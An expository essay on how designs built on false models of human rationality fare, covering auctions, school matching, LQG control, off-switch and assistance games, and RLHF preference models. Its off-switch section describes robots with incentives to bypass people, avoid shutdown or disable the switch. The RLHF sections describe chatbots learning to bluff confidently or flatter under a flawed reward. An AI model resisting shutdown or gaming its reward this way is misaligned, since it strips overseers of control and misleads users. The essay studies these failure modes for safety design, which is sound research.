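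Researchers in value learning could similarly give people known goals, record how those people behave with a machine, and see whether ordinary users behave the same way. But people who want different things can behave similarly, as with the driver on the coast road. There was also other evidence about the spectrum auctions. Similar licences sold for similar prices, and firms resold few of them in the following years, which suggests that the firms still thought the licences worth having. But the historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah argues that the auctions succeeded only in raising money, and failed in other aims such as spreading ownership and bringing wireless service to rural areas.

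Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that the models served as "open formulas". For example, economists might use a model to derive the claim that open bidding reduces the winner's curse under certain conditions, without specifying those conditions. Experimenters then had to find a set of rules, software and surroundings in which the claim was true. On this view, the $20 billion is evidence that the finished auction worked, but not evidence for the models of rational bidders that inspired it.

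Their best evidence is that much the same theory was available in countries where auctions went wrong. In the early 1990s New Zealand used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The government set no minimum price, and a student won the licence for a small-town television station with a bid of $5. Nobody else had bid, so he paid nothing. In Australia in 1993, an unknown bidder outbid Rupert Murdoch and other major bidders for a satellite television licence, then failed to pay. The rules required no deposit and set no penalty for default, and the resales that followed delayed pay television by nearly a year.

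Still, Alexandrova and Northcott accept that the FCC couldn't have designed its auction without the theory. The case supports using rational-actor models to find designs worth testing, but not skipping the tests.

### The same design in another country

Testing a design in one setting doesn't show that it will work in another. In 2000 and 2001 several European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares the results.

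| Auction | Format | Licences | Bidders | Euros raised per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2000 | Rising price | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | Rising price | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Italy, October 2000 | Rising price | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Switzerland, late 2000 | Rising price | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | Sealed bids | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Britain had four established phone companies and at first planned to sell only four licences. Its advisers feared that newcomers would stay away from an auction with a rising price, because an established company could always outbid them. They therefore designed an auction that would end with a round of sealed bids, so that a newcomer might win by surprise, and the design did very well in laboratory tests. When a fifth licence became available, at least one had to go to a newcomer, so Britain could safely use the simpler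 rising-price auction, and nine newcomers took part.

The Dutch copied this auction, but they had five established companies and five licences. Klemperer had warned in the Dutch press that few newcomers would bother to bid. Only one did, and it dropped out after a rival threatened to sue it for bidding. The Swiss government let firms team up at the last minute, and in the week before the auction the field shrank from nine bidders to four, one for each licence. They paid little more than the minimum price. Austria copied a German auction in which firms bid for twelve small blocks of spectrum. Six firms entered, and the largest told reporters that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others did the same. The bidding soon stopped with two blocks going to each firm, and the auction raised 100 euros per resident, compared with 615 in Germany.

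Fading enthusiasm for 3G also explains some of the variation. By 2001 analysts expected only about 50 euros per head, so Denmark's 95 was a success. But falling valuations can't explain Switzerland's 20, because the Swiss regulator had predicted about 400 euros per head five days before the auction. Klemperer was also the British government's main auction theorist, so he is partly judging his own work.

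The problem with the copied design was its assumption that enough firms would compete, which was true in Britain but not in Switzerland. Irrational bidding wasn't to blame in any of these countries, since it makes sense to stay out of an auction you expect to lose, or to join forces with a rival. Klemperer notes in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) that some of the auctions that "worked very badly" had leading economists among their designers.

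### Applicants who rank against their own interests

Bidders in the spectrum auctions were large companies with paid advisers. Economists have also designed systems for ordinary people, such as those that assign young doctors to hospitals and children to schools. Many of these systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list and is considered first for their top choice. Each programme provisionally accepts the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest, who are then considered for their next choice. A programme can drop someone it has provisionally accepted if it ranks a new applicant higher. When every applicant either holds a place or has run out of choices, the provisional places become final.

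Under this procedure, applicants can do no better than to rank programmes in the order they prefer them. Someone who prefers a famous programme to a local one risks nothing by listing the famous one first. If it rejects her, the local programme considers her just as it would have if she had listed it first. Economists call a procedure strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

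Checking whether applicants report truthfully is usually hard, because nobody else knows what they want. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found an exception in the system that assigns Israeli students to graduate programmes in psychology. Two of them had helped to design that system. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions. The smallest master's scholarships were worth about $2,000 a year, and the largest about $23,000, slightly more than the median Israeli salary. Almost everyone should therefore rank the funded place higher.

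In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5%) either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. Every email from the system had included a warning that misreporting could only hurt applicants. In a later survey, the most common reasons applicants gave for doing this were that their chances were slim and that they wanted to improve their odds of admission.

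*The mechanism is truthful, why aren't you?* (2017) reviews similar evidence from several countries and links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting stronger competition. In Israel, applicants whom no programme wanted were about twice as likely to misreport as the others. The errors depended on the applicants' prospects, so they weren't random noise.

The mistakes did less harm than you might expect from their number. When Hassidim and colleagues corrected the lists and ran the procedure again, they found that between 3 and 10 applicants had lost a scholarship by misreporting. Most of the others who misreported wouldn't have won one anyway. Applicants may have made other mistakes that nobody could detect, but on this evidence the system tolerated a good deal of irrationality.

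Falsely assuming that applicants' lists are truthful can be safe for assigning places, but the lists are much less reliable as a measure of what people want. A researcher who took them at face value would conclude that about a fifth of these applicants preferred to turn down free money. Hassidim and colleagues point out that economists often estimate preferences from such lists by assuming they are truthful, and then use the estimates to compare policies.

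### Asking people to reason less

If people make mistakes even under strategy-proof rules, where honesty is the best strategy, designers can try to make the advantage of honesty easier to see. The economist Shengwu Li explains in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) why some of these rules are harder to understand than others.

The second-price auction that embarrassed New Zealand is strategy-proof, so if a painting is worth $10 to you, you can do no better than bid $10. Bidding $11 makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. But you have to consider each possible rival bid separately to see this. Someone who doesn't may think only that a bid of $11 could win the painting for $6, while a bid of $10 could lose it.

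An auction with a rising price takes less reasoning. While the price is below $10, you can stay in and drop out later if it reaches $10, so the worst that can happen is that you get nothing, which is also what you get if you drop out now. You don't need to think about what anyone else will do.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, from the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy and these strategies together produce the intended result. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone can recognise as best without working through the possibilities case by case.

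He tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In one game, each group divided four cash prizes worth between nothing and $1.25, and each player had a random priority score. In one version, all four players submitted a ranking of the prizes, and a computer went through the players in order of priority, giving each the highest-ranked prize left on their list. In the other, the players took turns picking from the prizes that were left. The best strategy is to rank the prizes by value in the first version and to pick the largest one left in the second, and the two versions should produce the same result.

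| | Players submit rankings | Players pick in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, prizes up to $1.25 | 36% | 7% |
| One round, prizes up to $15 | 40% | 8% |

The table shows the share of games that ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the best strategy. Higher stakes didn't reduce the errors. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the ranking games and found that the same player was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest priority score as with the highest. Because the scores were random, this shows that poor prospects themselves cause misreporting.

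Li also compared sealed-bid second-price auctions with auctions in which the price rose. In the first five rounds, the price was wrong by an average of $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with a rising price. This comparison is less clear because bidders in the rising-price auction could also see how many others were still in. When later experimenters tested the two differences separately, almost all of the effect came from this extra information rather than the rising price.

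Designers can't always make a procedure this simple. Li proves that a standard method for trading goods without money has no obviously strategy-proof version when there are three or more traders. Others have shown that deferred acceptance has no such version when schools rank pupils in certain ways.

Such procedures also help only people who know what they want. Li's students could all see that $1.25 was worth more than $1. Joe, who prefers whichever food is at the front of the counter, can easily pick in turn, but his choice will still depend on the display. Value learning can still use the same general idea. It is easier for people to choose between two meals in front of them than to rank every meal they might ever want, so they are less likely to make a mistake in reasoning.

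### A controller with no safety margin

The same problem arises in control engineering, where the model contains no people. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard way to keep a machine steady. The engineer models the machine by assuming that effects are proportional to causes and disturbances follow a bell curve, then chooses how heavily to penalise errors and effort. If the model is exact, no other controller has a lower expected penalty.

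An LQG controller has two parts. A filter combines noisy sensor readings with the model's predictions to estimate what the machine is doing, and a regulator uses this estimate to calculate the next command to the motor. If the sensors measured everything perfectly, the regulator could work without the filter and would keep the machine stable as long as the motor was more than half as strong as the model assumed. Engineers wondered whether the full controller had a similar safety margin, and Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that none is guaranteed.

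His example is a machine that falls over if left alone, like a broom balanced on someone's hand. Let m be the real strength of the motor divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is exact. The machine can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df)

where f is at least 4 and rises as the engineer penalises errors more heavily relative to effort, and d is at least 4 and rises with the assumed strength of outside disturbances relative to sensor noise. With both at 4, the machine falls if the motor is more than 6.25% stronger than the model assumes. With both at 10, it falls if the motor is more than 1% stronger. By choosing d and f large enough, one can make the margin as small as one likes.

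When the motor is too strong, each command moves the machine further than the filter predicts, so the filter's estimate is wrong. The regulator bases the next command on that estimate, which causes another unpredicted movement. The more sharply the filter and regulator respond, the smaller the model error needed to start this cycle. Doyle noted that many engineers had thought larger values of d and f would make a controller less sensitive to errors, when they could make it more sensitive.

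Lecture notes on control from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that such a controller may work very well at m = 1 but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. They advise students to use the time the method saves to check the result. Many LQG controllers are safe enough. *Allowable parameter variations and robustness recovery in LQG regulators* finds that their tolerance for error is often, but not always, small, and describes a method called loop transfer recovery for restoring it.

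In loop transfer recovery, the engineer adds an imaginary disturbance at the motor to the filter's model. The filter then relies less on predictions of what each command will do and more on sensor readings. In a version of Doyle's machine where disturbances act only through the motor, a standard controller works for values of m between about 0.91 and 1.08. Making the assumed disturbance a million times stronger widens the range to between 0.52 and 6. The new controller is no longer the best one for the original model, because it reacts more to sensor noise. But it is much safer if the original model is wrong, even though the filter's model is now less realistic.

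Doyle's result helped start the field of robust control, in which engineers design for a range of models instead of one. An engineer might require the machine to stay upright for any m between 0.8 and 1.2, then look for the controller with the best worst-case performance over that range. This guarantee holds only if the real motor is within the range, which engineers can check by measuring the motor.

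### Building on a false model of people

One condition these cases suggest for designing from a false model is to test the complete design with people, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. Plott's team did this with students and the FCC's own software, whereas the Dutch relied on an auction's success in a country that, unlike theirs, had more licences than established companies. A machine that learns what people want will move between settings far more often than an auction design does, and nobody can test it in all of them.

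Another approach is to fit the environment to the model. The FCC pushed bidders towards behaving as the theory assumed by demanding deposits and penalising firms that withdrew their bids. Australia let its bidders withdraw without penalty, and Switzerland let them stop competing with each other. This approach is riskier for value learning, because a penalty changes how a firm bids but not what a licence is worth to it, while pressing a person to choose consistently may change what they want.

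It also helps to require less of the people involved. The Israeli system required too much of applicants, many of whom could not follow why honesty was their best strategy, and repeated advice did not solve the problem.

Finally, designers should avoid optimising hard against a model they know is inexact, as Doyle's example shows. A machine that searches for the best option is subject to a version of the winner's curse. Suppose someone's usual choice is worth 1 to them, and the machine has the correct value for it. Every alternative is worth 0, but the machine estimates these values with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. With one alternative, the machine wrongly picks it over the usual choice 16% of the time. With ten alternatives, it picks one of them 82% of the time, and with a hundred, practically always. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but a wider search is more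 likely to include one that is much too high.

A machine could borrow from robust control and choose an action that works well under every plausible explanation of a person's behaviour. If the driver likes the coast, the coast road is worth 3 to her and the inland road 0. If she is only mistaken about the travel times, the values are reversed. With a 95% probability that she likes the coast, taking the coast road has an expected value of 2.85. Telling her the travel times and letting her choose gives 2.8 in either case, because the delay reduces the value by 0.2. The robust choice is to tell her, which gives up 0.05 on average but avoids leaving her with nothing if the machine is wrong about what she likes.

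This works for the driver because the travel times settle which option is better, but no such fact settles whether cake or fruit is better for Joe. If the machine lets him choose, the order in which it lists them may determine which he picks.

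## What AI designs ask of human rationality

A machine that tells the driver the travel times and lets her choose relies on her to choose well. Assistance games, a family of designs for helpful AI systems, also rely on people to choose well whenever the machine leaves a decision to them. RLHF relies on people to compare a chatbot's answers in the way a particular formula describes. Real people do neither perfectly, and how much this matters depends on what the machine does with their decisions.

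### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same setting and share one reward function, but at first only the person knows what it is. The machine does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to learn what she wants by watching her, asking her or waiting for her to decide. An influential version from 2016 is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

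*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it can't achieve that goal once somebody has switched it off. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

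Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains on average whenever it assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

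If she misjudges the action with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε

which is more than 0.2 only if ε is below 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so in this example it should wait only for someone less likely to be mistaken than it is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

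The robot's incentive to wait can shrink very quickly as it becomes surer. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ²s − |μ|c

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. For a perfect judge and a mean of 1, waiting adds 0.083 when σ is 1 but only 0.004 when σ is 0.5, so even a slight cost of delay would outweigh it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates people's preferences by machine learning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if its estimates include some uncertainty.

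In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also note that in their game the robot can learn about the action only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

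Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with Boltzmann's rule, under which people err less often when more is at stake. With β = 1, the person in the example misjudges the action 27% of the time. If the action were worth +10 or −10, she would misjudge it about once in 22,000 times. Serious mistakes often don't follow this pattern. Someone who wrongly believes a poisonous mushroom is edible will let the robot cook it, however high the stakes.

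The robot may therefore be wrong about how reliable a person is. The table shows the average result when the action has a 60% chance of being good.

| | She errs 5% of the time | She errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot trusts her and waits | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Robot distrusts her and acts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A robot that trusts an unreliable person loses 0.10 in expected value, while one that distrusts a reliable person loses 0.35 and also takes away her ability to stop it. The loss from misplaced trust grows as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. At 99% confidence, waiting for someone who errs half the time loses 0.49. Designers might still have a good reason to build a robot that treats adults as perfectly rational, although they aren't. The robot would sometimes obey a mistaken order, but it would have no reason to bypass anyone if the rest of its model was right.

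### When the rest of the model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the robot's beliefs about the person's values are wrong. Suppose a programmer drops a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the action is worth +1 in both cases and that waiting is worth 1 − ε. It will act, and if the person objects, it will attribute the objection to human error. The proof that waiting never hurts doesn't apply, because it requires those beliefs to be correct. Carey argues that a wrong starting belief about the person's values can have the same effect as a wrong reward function.

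An engineer could program the robot to shut down whenever someone tells it to. In Carey's examples, this works only if the robot can't avoid situations in which people could give the order. A robot that can avoid them will, because staying on still has a higher expected reward. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. A large reward makes even a correctly built robot shut itself down needlessly. A reward that exactly makes up for what the robot would lose leaves it indifferent, so any trivial advantage, such as a use for the switch's spare parts, would make it avoid the switch.

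Some of the off-switch game's designers had already proposed a way to detect a faulty model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions were poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey replies that a robot might fail to distinguish two actions, such as shutting down and carrying on. It would then count its predictions as correct whichever of the two the person chose, and after the trial it would carry on when told to shut down.

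The trial would catch many errors, since a badly wrong model of people usually predicts badly. But it would miss the error about the driver on the coast road, because a robot that models her as liking the coast would still predict every one of her orders correctly.

Carey's cases show that a wrong model can remove the incentive to defer, but not how often this would happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work and advised designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Carey doubts that designers could do this for everything that might matter, and would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is faulty. Without such a module, an assistance game, like Doyle's controller, has no guaranteed margin for error.

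### Helping people build houses

A full solution to an assistance game may also require the person to choose actions that help the machine understand her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why pursuing her goal may not be enough to reveal it. Suppose a robot thinks a woman is equally likely to want lunch or a place to read. The kitchen is the only good place for lunch, while the kitchen and the study are equally good for reading. If she goes to the kitchen, the probability that she wants lunch rises to two thirds, and it would rise no further even if the robot knew she was perfectly rational.

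She could settle the matter by taking out a frying pan on her way to the table, but she would have to realise that the robot needed the hint. In general, working out the best joint plan is too hard even for computers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that this is true even when all the players want the same thing. It adds that nobody had found a learning algorithm that provably plays assistance games optimally.

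In practice, researchers therefore usually fix a model of the human in advance and train the machine to respond to it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in the building game Minecraft. A person starts building a house from a blueprint. The assistant can't see the blueprint, but it can also place and remove blocks. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one. This game has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had at most about 20.

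A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant placed most blocks wrongly early in training and so learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure like those in chess and Go programs uses these predictions to plan.

The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight human models, including the four below. A lower loss means the model better predicted what real people did when building alone.

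| Human model | Prediction loss | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward with some randomness, roughly as Boltzmann's rule describes | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates them, but also searches for reward | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model closest to Boltzmann rationality was the worst predictor. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000 for the move a person actually made, compared with about 1 in 7 for the model that combines imitation and search. Pure imitation predicted single moves slightly better than the combination, but its small errors built up and it fell far behind real people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination, so the assumption that people pursue a goal was still useful once recordings of real people constrained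 the model of how they pursue it.

With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy a human helper built 3%. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person knocked out a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

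These results counter the objection that assistance games work only in toy problems. They don't test whether people have a reward function, because the blueprint supplied one. Someone designing their own house might change their mind about the walls after seeing them, and the assistant would treat that change as a correction to its guess about what they wanted.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The judge would still give a low score to a chatbot that fooled the user, and a chatbot could score higher by asking questions when the task was unclear. Designers would depend on the simulated users behaving like real ones and on the written tasks matching what real people want.

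### What people compare

In RLHF, the human model enters when engineers interpret people's ratings. A rater sees two answers, A and B, and engineers fit a reward function r by assuming that

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann's rule applied to two options. The probability that a person chooses A over B is exp(βr(A)) divided by exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)). The engineers choose the r that makes the recorded comparisons most likely. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers have extended the same rule to reward functions that people write down and even to things they say.

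When raters compare sequences of actions, such as two clips of a robot, the formula needs a single number for each clip. Most researchers add up the reward earned during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge by regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

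Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move until it reaches its depot. One clip shows it making two moves towards the depot, and another shows two moves away. The van scores −2 in both clips, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will be evenly split. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip.

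Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game of this kind and collected 1,812 comparisons. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% (average log loss 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for the summed-reward model and 50% (0.69) for guessing. Regret describes people better, but it leaves most of the variation in their choices unexplained. The researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to see, so people often couldn't have judged regret accurately.

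Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why training often works even when raters judge by regret and engineers assume they judge by summed reward. The function the engineers fit, which they take for a reward function, measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. A move towards the depot scores 0 and a move away scores −2, so a machine that tries to collect the highest total will still drive straight to the depot. The engineers' mistake about what the fitted numbers mean cancels their mistake about how people judge.

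The same reasoning may explain why engineers can train a chatbot as if the conversation ended with its next answer, as they usually do. If raters already consider how an answer will affect the rest of the conversation, the fitted score includes those effects, so ignoring later turns during training does no harm.

The cancellation depends on the best action scoring exactly 0. The data don't guarantee this, because when the clips are equally long, adding the same number to every move's score leaves the comparisons unchanged. If the van's scores come out 1.5 too high, a move towards the depot scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. The van can then gain 1 point by driving forwards and back, so it will shuttle for ever instead of arriving. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 runs,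 and in 73 of those, the direction of the bias, towards or away from finishing, predicted which method would do better. The researchers warn engineers against concluding that the summed-reward model is safe.

A score for actions also gives little guidance when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, the van's old scores still favour the move onto the bridge, whereas a machine that had learned the goal of reaching the depot could plan another route.

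### Raters who disagree

Bradley–Terry also assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single reward function. Suppose a chatbot can reply to someone's poem with frank criticism, gentle criticism or flattery. Sixty per cent of raters rank frank criticism first, gentle criticism second and flattery last. The other 40% rank gentle criticism first, flattery second and frank criticism last. If the raters compare each pair equally often, gentle criticism wins 70% of its comparisons, frank criticism 60% and flattery 20%.

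| Reply | Against frank | Against gentle | Against flattering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward function ranks gentle criticism first and predicts that 58% of raters will prefer it to frank criticism, when only 40% do. This happens because the best fit matches each reply's average share of wins, even if it gets particular pairs wrong. It therefore ranks the replies by their average shares, which gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others the voters rank below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) traces this effect to hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rating but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

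Gentle criticism may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the engineers never decided to use the Borda count, and its result depends on which other replies are in the data. If the data had left out flattery, frank criticism would have won by 60% to 40%.

Every rater in this example is perfectly consistent, so giving suspect comparisons a lower β, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes, wouldn't help. Estimating a spread of scores for each reply would help more. The engineers could then see that people disagree about frank criticism, and train the chatbot to ask which kind of feedback the poet wants.

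### How training magnifies an error

A small error in the fitted reward function can become a large one once engineers train a chatbot on it. They usually look for the chatbot that maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the original chatbot

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the chatbot they started with, and λ sets its size. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out what this does when part of the reward is spurious. The trained chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

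original probability × exp(reward / λ)

and Gans writes the reward as

reward = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the answer's true quality, s is some irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour, and α is the weight on quality.

Suppose s is a confident tone and α is 0.6, so quality counts for more than tone. A careful answer with a quality of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.62, while a bluffing answer with a quality of 0.5 and a confidence of 1 gets 0.70. The original chatbot bluffs 10% of the time.

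| Penalty λ | Chatbot bluffs | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 0.50 |

The reward function is the same in every trained case. A gap of only 0.08 has little effect on what the chatbot says when the penalty is large, but determines almost all of it when the penalty is small.

An error in the human model can make the chatbot exploit the spurious part of the reward more strongly. If engineers assume half the true β, they infer gaps in reward twice as large. Skalse and Abate showed that this leaves the ranking of policies intact, but doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving λ. Engineers can compensate by adjusting λ if they have some other way to tell that the answers are getting worse.

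The penalty is a standard part of RLHF, so developers already limit how far they rely on the fitted reward. Gans recommends a larger penalty when the reward may be wrong, but this also means the chatbot learns less from the part of the reward that is right. Gans proves that when the reward matches true quality, training on it never makes the answers worse on average.

Another way to rely less on the fitted reward is to leave the chatbot as it is and use a separate program to score its answers. Gans notes that many deployed systems already contain such programs, which help decide whether to show an answer, refuse, try again or pass the question to a person. Developers can then change their standards without retraining the chatbot. But if the scoring program also rewards a confident tone, picking the highest-scoring of a thousand answers will favour bluffing too.

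### Training raters to fit the formula

Engineers could try to make people fit the existing formula instead of looking for a better one, much as auction designers fitted the environment to their model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They tried to influence some participants to follow the summed-reward model and others to follow the regret model, and compared each group with people they had not tried to influence.

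| What the researchers did | Target | Did comparisons fit the target better? | Did the learned reward function work better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's summed reward or regret | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
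| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Engineers can't display the figures in practice, because they would need to know the reward function already. The other experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs, so the evidence for better reward functions is weak. Rewording the question takes the least effort. To steer people towards summed reward, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to steer them towards regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to steer people towards a third model significantly shifted them towards regret instead.

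People who had learned to calculate summed reward judged as the engineers' formula assumes, but the reward function learned from their comparisons was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model itself, because comparisons made under it may not contain enough information to identify the reward function. Making the assumption true removed one source of error but also some of what people's ordinary judgements would have revealed. For example, a rater who only adds up points has no preference between the van's two clips, while a rater who judges by regret reveals where the depot is.

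Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could distinguish the two in their game because they had told everyone how many points each outcome was worth. Engineers who train a chatbot have no such point values. If they teach a rater to ask which of two replies about leaving a job reflects better decision-making, they can't tell whether she is now reporting her own values more clearly or has adopted their idea of a good decision.
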